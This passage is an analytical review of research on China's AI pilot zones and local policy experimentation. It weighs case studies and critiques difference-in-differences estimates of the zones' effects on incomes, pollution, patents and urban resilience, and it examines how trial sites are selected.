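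Tsai and Lin's example is a campaign, begun in 2014, to promote business start-ups. Guangdong used it to attract high-tech companies. Fujian, which faces Taiwan, had to combine it with the Party's effort to win over Taiwanese people. When in 2018 the central government published 31 measures to attract Taiwanese businesses and workers, Fujian offered better terms, including 300,000 yuan for people with doctorates. The province could decide how generous to be in pursuing a goal the central government had chosen. Tsai and Lin conclude that top-level design allows less local discretion than Heilmann's model did.

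In ten Chinese cities, the share of regulations that were experimental generally rose between 2010 and 2019, according to Heffer and Schubert's *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023). They were testing many scholars' claim that local experimentation was in decline because Xi's anti-corruption campaign had made officials afraid to take risks. In a sample of more than 3,000 city government regulations, they counted a regulation as experimental if it authorised, called for or built on a trial, demonstration, model or pilot. The share dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 but had recovered by 2016. Over the whole decade it fell in only one city, and only slightly.

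Heffer and Schubert attribute the recovery to the risk that officials under Xi came to face if they refused to experiment. Under earlier leaders, an official could gain from a successful experiment but lost little by not trying one. From 2015 the Party punished officials for "inaction", and in 2019 it told evaluators to mark down those who lacked initiative or avoided trouble. Officials also became more likely to ask for permission before starting an experiment.

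If leaders keep demanding innovation, officials have a reason to call ordinary work a pilot, and the share of documents counted as "experimental" will rise even if nobody tries anything new. Heffer and Schubert's case studies help with this problem, though the two researchers accept that they can't draw broad conclusions from two cities. In Foshan, Guangdong, the head of the commerce bureau advertised government jobs for foreigners in 2013, three months before his bureau drafted a request for approval. The Ministry of Commerce held the scheme up as an example the next year. The idea was new and came from a local official, but the scheme began before the pressure to experiment peaked.

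The number of trials can therefore rise even as local officials have less choice over what to test. An official who has to run an experiment, and who may suffer if it fails, has good reason to choose one the central government already wants.

### How much cities decide for themselves

Ryan Featherston, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, thinks this limits what the AI pilot zones can achieve. In CSIS's *Location Is Everything* (2026), he argues that the zones' prescribed focus areas reflect a top-down approach, which may produce less than clusters that form through the market. He writes that China's government knows how to build the physical infrastructure for AI, but that innovation depends more on bringing talented people together.

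The science ministry did attach priorities to each zone, as Featherston says, but applicant cities drafted their own plans first, so a priority in an approval notice may have begun as the city's idea. Featherston does not compare the applications with the notices, which would show how often the ministry changed the cities' proposals. His prediction about innovation is a separate claim that needs evidence on results.

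Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025) that American federalism leaves more room than China's system for different rules and local experiments, and that strong courts and several levels of government make the American system more resilient. She considers China's system friendlier to business but more centralised and volatile. An American state can pass an AI law that the federal government opposes, and the law stands unless Congress or a court overrides it. A Chinese city makes law with powers that the central government has granted, and the national legislature can annul what it passes.

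However, legal powers alone do not determine how differently local governments behave. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) collected 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022, and compared the provinces' main plans with the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The State Council's plan mentioned national security eight times, while the provinces' main plans mentioned it four times in total. Provincial leaders wrote mostly about growth and competing with other provinces. The State Council's 2020 target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan, but the provincial targets added up to about 432 billion.

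Guangxi, a region on the border with Vietnam, is poor but issued 20 AI policies in the period, more than Guangdong or Zhejiang. It built its plans around trade and technology links with South-East Asia. Khanal and colleagues credit the region's activity to the enthusiasm of its leaders. They conclude that China's AI drive is not a single, well-coordinated national effort.

Khanal and colleagues have strong evidence on local goals but weaker evidence on experimentation, because a province can set a higher target or subsidise a different industry without testing a new rule. They also suspect that some of the provinces that responded fastest simply copied the central plan to show loyalty.

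Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that cities compete for titles such as AI pilot zone and choose how strictly to enforce rules in order to attract important firms. In 2022 Wuhan was among the first cities to let the technology company Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who is liable when such a car causes harm. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator gave its approval.

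Cheng and Lim's best example of a local trial taken up by a national regulator is in Shaanxi, the province around Xi'an. In 2017, the provincial authorities let the online retailer JD.com test drone deliveries before national approval. The following year, the aviation regulator put JD.com in charge of an official drone logistics pilot in the province. They see this as the regulator adopting something that Shaanxi had already set up.

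These cases are the most relevant to the dispute because local officials acted before the central government had settled the rules. They weaken the view that Chinese cities only carry out instructions, and officials had more freedom in them than in the ethics-review pilot, where the central rule came first. But they provide little evidence in favour of the AI pilot zones in particular. JD.com's tests began before the programme existed, Meituan flew under a local scheme for low-altitude airspace, and Wuhan's taxis ran on city permits. Shaanxi's trial also led to another pilot rather than a national rule.

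One of Wuhan's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian in 2024, and the accident drew new attention to safety procedures and insurance. Cheng and Lim do not report that it changed national policy.

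## Measured effects of the zones and the limits of the evidence

No official assessment of the AI pilot zones has been published, so most of the evidence on their results comes from economists working with city statistics. In 2026 they credited the zones with narrower income gaps, cleaner growth, more patents and more resilient cities. They usually use difference-in-differences, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in places that got the policy with changes in places that did not.

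### Comparing changes between cities

In an invented example, one city gets an AI pilot zone at the end of 2019 and another does not. By 2022, the first has grown from 100 AI companies to 140 and the second from 60 to 80. Attributing all 40 of the first city's new companies to the zone would overstate its effect, because some would have appeared anyway as the industry grew. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second city's gain of 20 from the first city's gain of 40, which gives an estimated effect of 20 companies.

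With many cities and years, researchers do the same thing with an equation. Han (2023), in *The Impact of Industrial Zone*, a study of China's older national high-tech zones, writes it like this:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + δDᵢₜ + Xᵢₜβ + εᵢₜ

Y is the outcome in city i and year t. α stands for whatever stays the same about a city, such as its location, and λ for whatever affects all cities in a given year, such as a recession. D is 1 once a city has a zone and 0 otherwise. X covers other measured differences between cities, with β as their weights, and ε is everything left over. Researchers want to estimate δ, the average effect of having a zone.

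The method works only if both groups of cities would have changed by the same amount without the policy, an assumption called parallel trends. Suppose the two invented cities looked like this over a longer period:

| AI companies | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with a zone from the end of 2019 | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| City without a zone | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Suppose one city gained 40 companies before it had a zone and 40 afterwards, while a city without a zone gained 20 in each period. If those trends would have continued anyway, the zone had no effect, but comparing the two cities' growth after it opened would still attribute 20 companies to it. Estimates of the AI pilot zones' effects are open to this error because the ministry admitted cities that already had strong research and a large AI industry.

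### Incomes, pollution and resilience

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Narrow the Urban–Rural Income Inequality?*, studied 257 cities from 2012 to 2023. Seventeen of them had an AI pilot zone. They left out Shenzhen because it has no rural districts. They measured inequality as the ratio of average urban to average rural disposable income in each city, and they report that the zones reduced this ratio by about 8.41 per cent.

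That percentage looks like a misreading of the paper's own result, which is an estimated fall of 0.0841 in a ratio that averages 2.275, or about 3.7 per cent. In an average city, the ratio of urban to rural income would fall from 2.28 to 2.19.

He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. Cities with zones gained more agricultural patents, and their governments mentioned AI more often in annual work reports. Neither finding shows that AI raised farmers' incomes, and a government has an obvious reason to mention AI more often after its city is named a pilot zone.

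Jiang, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Unlocking Green Growth*, measured "green economic efficiency" in 267 cities from 2007 to 2023. Their index compares a city's output with the capital, labour and energy it uses, and is reduced for sulphur dioxide, industrial smoke and dust, and wastewater, but not for carbon dioxide. They estimate that a zone raised the index by 0.132 and describe this as an improvement of 13.22 per cent. But the index averages 0.348, so the increase would be 38 per cent of the average. An increase of that size would be remarkable within five years of the start of a programme with no dedicated central budget.

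The same researchers found that patenting rose in cities with zones. The size of their estimates suggests that they used logarithms of the patent counts. If so, the zones raised the number of patents granted by about 34 per cent and the number of green patents by about 59 per cent. Innovation is closer to the zones' purpose than wastewater is, but a patent count does not show how useful the inventions were or how many involved AI.

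Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, compared 283 cities from 2010 to 2023 and found that the zones raised an index of urban resilience by 0.038. Infrastructure resilience rose most (0.048), followed by ecological (0.044), social (0.036) and economic resilience (0.030). This order is strange for an AI programme, and a rich city that happened to be building more drains and parks at the time might show the same pattern. The index also depends on the components and weights researchers choose, and it is hard to translate 0.038 into anything a resident would notice.

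He et al. found no clear effect on the income gap in central and western China, in cities with weaker digital infrastructure or in cities with many university students. These null results are weak evidence too. For central and western cities, the estimate is a fall of 0.011, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.11, so the zones there may have narrowed the gap, widened it or left it unchanged.

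Jiang and colleagues likewise found no clear effect on green efficiency outside "central" cities, meaning the four municipalities, provincial capitals and a few others of special rank. Only two of the 18 zones, Suzhou and Deqing, fall outside that group, so this result is weak evidence of how a zone would perform in an ordinary city. Among central cities, the estimated effect is 0.067, half the main figure. This estimate is more useful because it compares zones with other large, well-connected cities.

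### How far the checks help

Because the ministry did not choose cities at random, the researchers ran several checks. In one, He and colleagues picked 17 cities at random, treated them as if they had the zones, and repeated this 500 times. Fewer than 1 per cent of the draws produced an effect as large as the real one, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a random draw contains mostly ordinary cities, so the real zones could stand out because their cities were different to begin with.

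A more relevant check is whether the two groups were already diverging before the zones opened. He and colleagues found no significant differences in earlier years. They also moved each zone's starting date one year earlier and got an effect of −0.050, which they dismiss as insignificant. That is about 60 per cent of the main estimate, and its margin of error includes the full main estimate. This test therefore cannot rule out an early change as large as the reported effect.

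Jiang and colleagues give a better answer, using a method designed for policies that start in different places at different times. They found an average difference of 0.006 before the zones opened and 0.069 afterwards. Steady faster growth, as in the invented example, would have made the first number larger.

But the cities could also have diverged after 2019 for reasons unrelated to their pilot zone status. Investment in AI grew quickly in those years, and cities that already had AI companies and researchers were likely to benefit most, with or without a zone. No test of earlier trends can rule this out. The pandemic is a similar problem. When He and colleagues dropped 2020 from their data, they still found an effect, but China kept strict controls until late 2022.

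Another approach is to match each zone with a city that had similar measured characteristics. This can remove differences in income or population, but it needs suitable partners, and there is no second Beijing or Shanghai without a zone. Matching also moved the two studies' results in opposite directions. The effect on the income ratio grew from −0.084 to about −0.148, while the effect on green efficiency nearly disappeared. The estimates by Jiang and colleagues depend heavily on the method:

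| Method | Estimated rise in the index | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.132 | 38% |
| Matched cities | 0.022 | 6% |
| Method for staggered starting dates | 0.047 | 14% |
| Instrumental variable | 0.504 | 145% |

All four estimates are positive and statistically significant, which the researchers take as confirmation, but the largest is 23 times the smallest. The results suggest that green efficiency rose somewhat faster in cities with zones, but give little idea of how much faster.

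The last row uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a city gets a zone but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Jiang and colleagues used the number of telephones per 100 residents in 1984, combined with current internet use. Cities with many telephones in 1984 were probably also richer and better connected in other ways, and the researchers treat the result only as supplementary evidence. The study by He and colleagues multiplied the number of post offices in 1984 by the previous year's zone status. This instrument is zero in every city without a zone, so it still depends on the ministry's choice of cities, which the test was supposed to remove.

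None of these checks separates the effects of the AI pilot zones from those of other programmes in the same cities. Many of the zones overlap with national high-tech zones, as CSIS notes, and Han attributes innovation in cities with high-tech zones to financial support, industrial clusters and spillovers between cities. In the equation, α absorbs the effect of an older programme if that effect stays constant. It can't absorb the effect of the industry ministry's AI application zones, which began at about the same time as the pilot zones. By February 2021, at least eight of the 18 places with an AI pilot zone also had an AI application zone. Jiang and colleagues controlled for one other programme, a broadband scheme, and He and colleagues for none, so their estimates may partly reflect the effects of the application zones. Researchers could test this by dropping the cities with both titles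 and checking whether the effect remains in the rest.

Only 69 of the income study's 3,084 yearly observations come from places that already had a zone, so one or two unusual cities could also change the result. More studies of the same 18 places would not solve this. Jiang and colleagues cite studies that use the zones to explain green innovation, energy use and public health. If these cities pulled ahead after 2019 for some other reason, all of these studies would tend to find a benefit, and their agreement would prove little. Studies that show no effect are also harder to publish.

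Finally, a zone may grow by drawing companies away from neighbouring cities. If ten companies move from the second invented city to the first, the method records an effect of 20, although China has no more AI companies than before.

### Why trial sites are rarely typical

China often tests policies in economically stronger places. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. In 80.7 per cent of them, the trial sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part, compared with around half if sites had been chosen at random. The gap was statistically significant in 50.5 per cent of the experiments, so positive selection is less certain in the others.

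China's main planning agency says that trial sites should be representative, but officials have other incentives. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion for local leaders, and leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more experiments. When a new minister took office, provinces where he or she had once worked received 28.8 per cent more experiments from that ministry. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives explain nearly half of the positive selection. They also found that sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer, and cities had to apply to become AI pilot zones.

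Local governments then try hard to make the trial succeed. During an experiment, participating counties spent about 5 per cent more on the policy area. Other counties made no similar increase when the policy went national. A trial therefore tests the policy together with extra money and attention that most places will not provide later.

Wang and Yang find that the central government only partly corrects for this. They looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial, income that was unrelated to the policy's merits. If a county's land revenue doubled, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Once policies spread, their effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller than in the trial sites. The published version, *Policy Experimentation in China* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), keeps the three main findings on selection,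 effort and incomplete correction.

One of Wang and Yang's cases shows how much the choice of sites can matter. From the early 2000s the government let provinces manage county finances directly, bypassing the cities in between. The first counties were relatively rich and grew faster under the new system, so the early rounds alone would have suggested that the reform worked. Poorer counties joined later and did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the average effect across the country would have been about zero. The trial ended in 2015, after more than ten rounds covering 1,246 counties, and the reform never became national policy.

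Wang and Yang make an exception for experimental zones such as the Shenzhen SEZ, which are meant to explore combinations of development policies rather than evaluate a single one. By that standard, choosing strong cities for the AI pilot zones was reasonable if the ministry wanted to see what a well-equipped city can do with AI.

But the science ministry also promised practices that other cities could copy, so it needs to know which part of the package worked and whether it would work in a weaker place. The effect studies are little help with this because their equations set D to 1 for every zone, whether the city tried driverless taxis, crop monitoring or loans against patents. A bad match can do harm, and *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) finds that top-down industrial policies are 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industry and private investment.

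A biased trial may still be better than none. About 46 per cent of the experiments in the 2021 study failed to become national policy, and the government may have avoided some expensive mistakes by not adopting them. Wang and Yang did not try to measure this benefit. They also note that officials usually just stop expanding a failed experiment and seldom cancel it openly. That makes it hard to interpret the science ministry's silence about the AI pilot zones since 2021.

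### Lessons from industrial parks

Research on industrial parks suggests a better way to measure the zones. *The birth of edge cities in China* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2017) measured productivity, wages and manufacturing jobs around 110 parks in eight large cities. About 70 per cent of the parks were associated with higher productivity nearby, according to CSIS. The other 30 per cent brought their surroundings no gain or a slight loss. Political connections may be part of the reason, since parks located mainly because of them produced less growth, according to the MIT Sustainable Urbanization Lab's *New Cities as Economic Engine*.

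The parks are a different programme, so the 30 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how many AI pilot zones failed. It does show that an average can hide many individual failures. A positive average effect across 18 zones could result from large gains in a few cities and none in the others.

Researchers could also use the parks study's local approach and compare companies in Liangjiang New Area, where Chongqing placed most of its policy trials, with similar companies elsewhere in the city. They would then not need to find another city like Chongqing. The comparison would reduce the selection problem but not remove it, because Liangjiang was already a favoured development district before the trials began.
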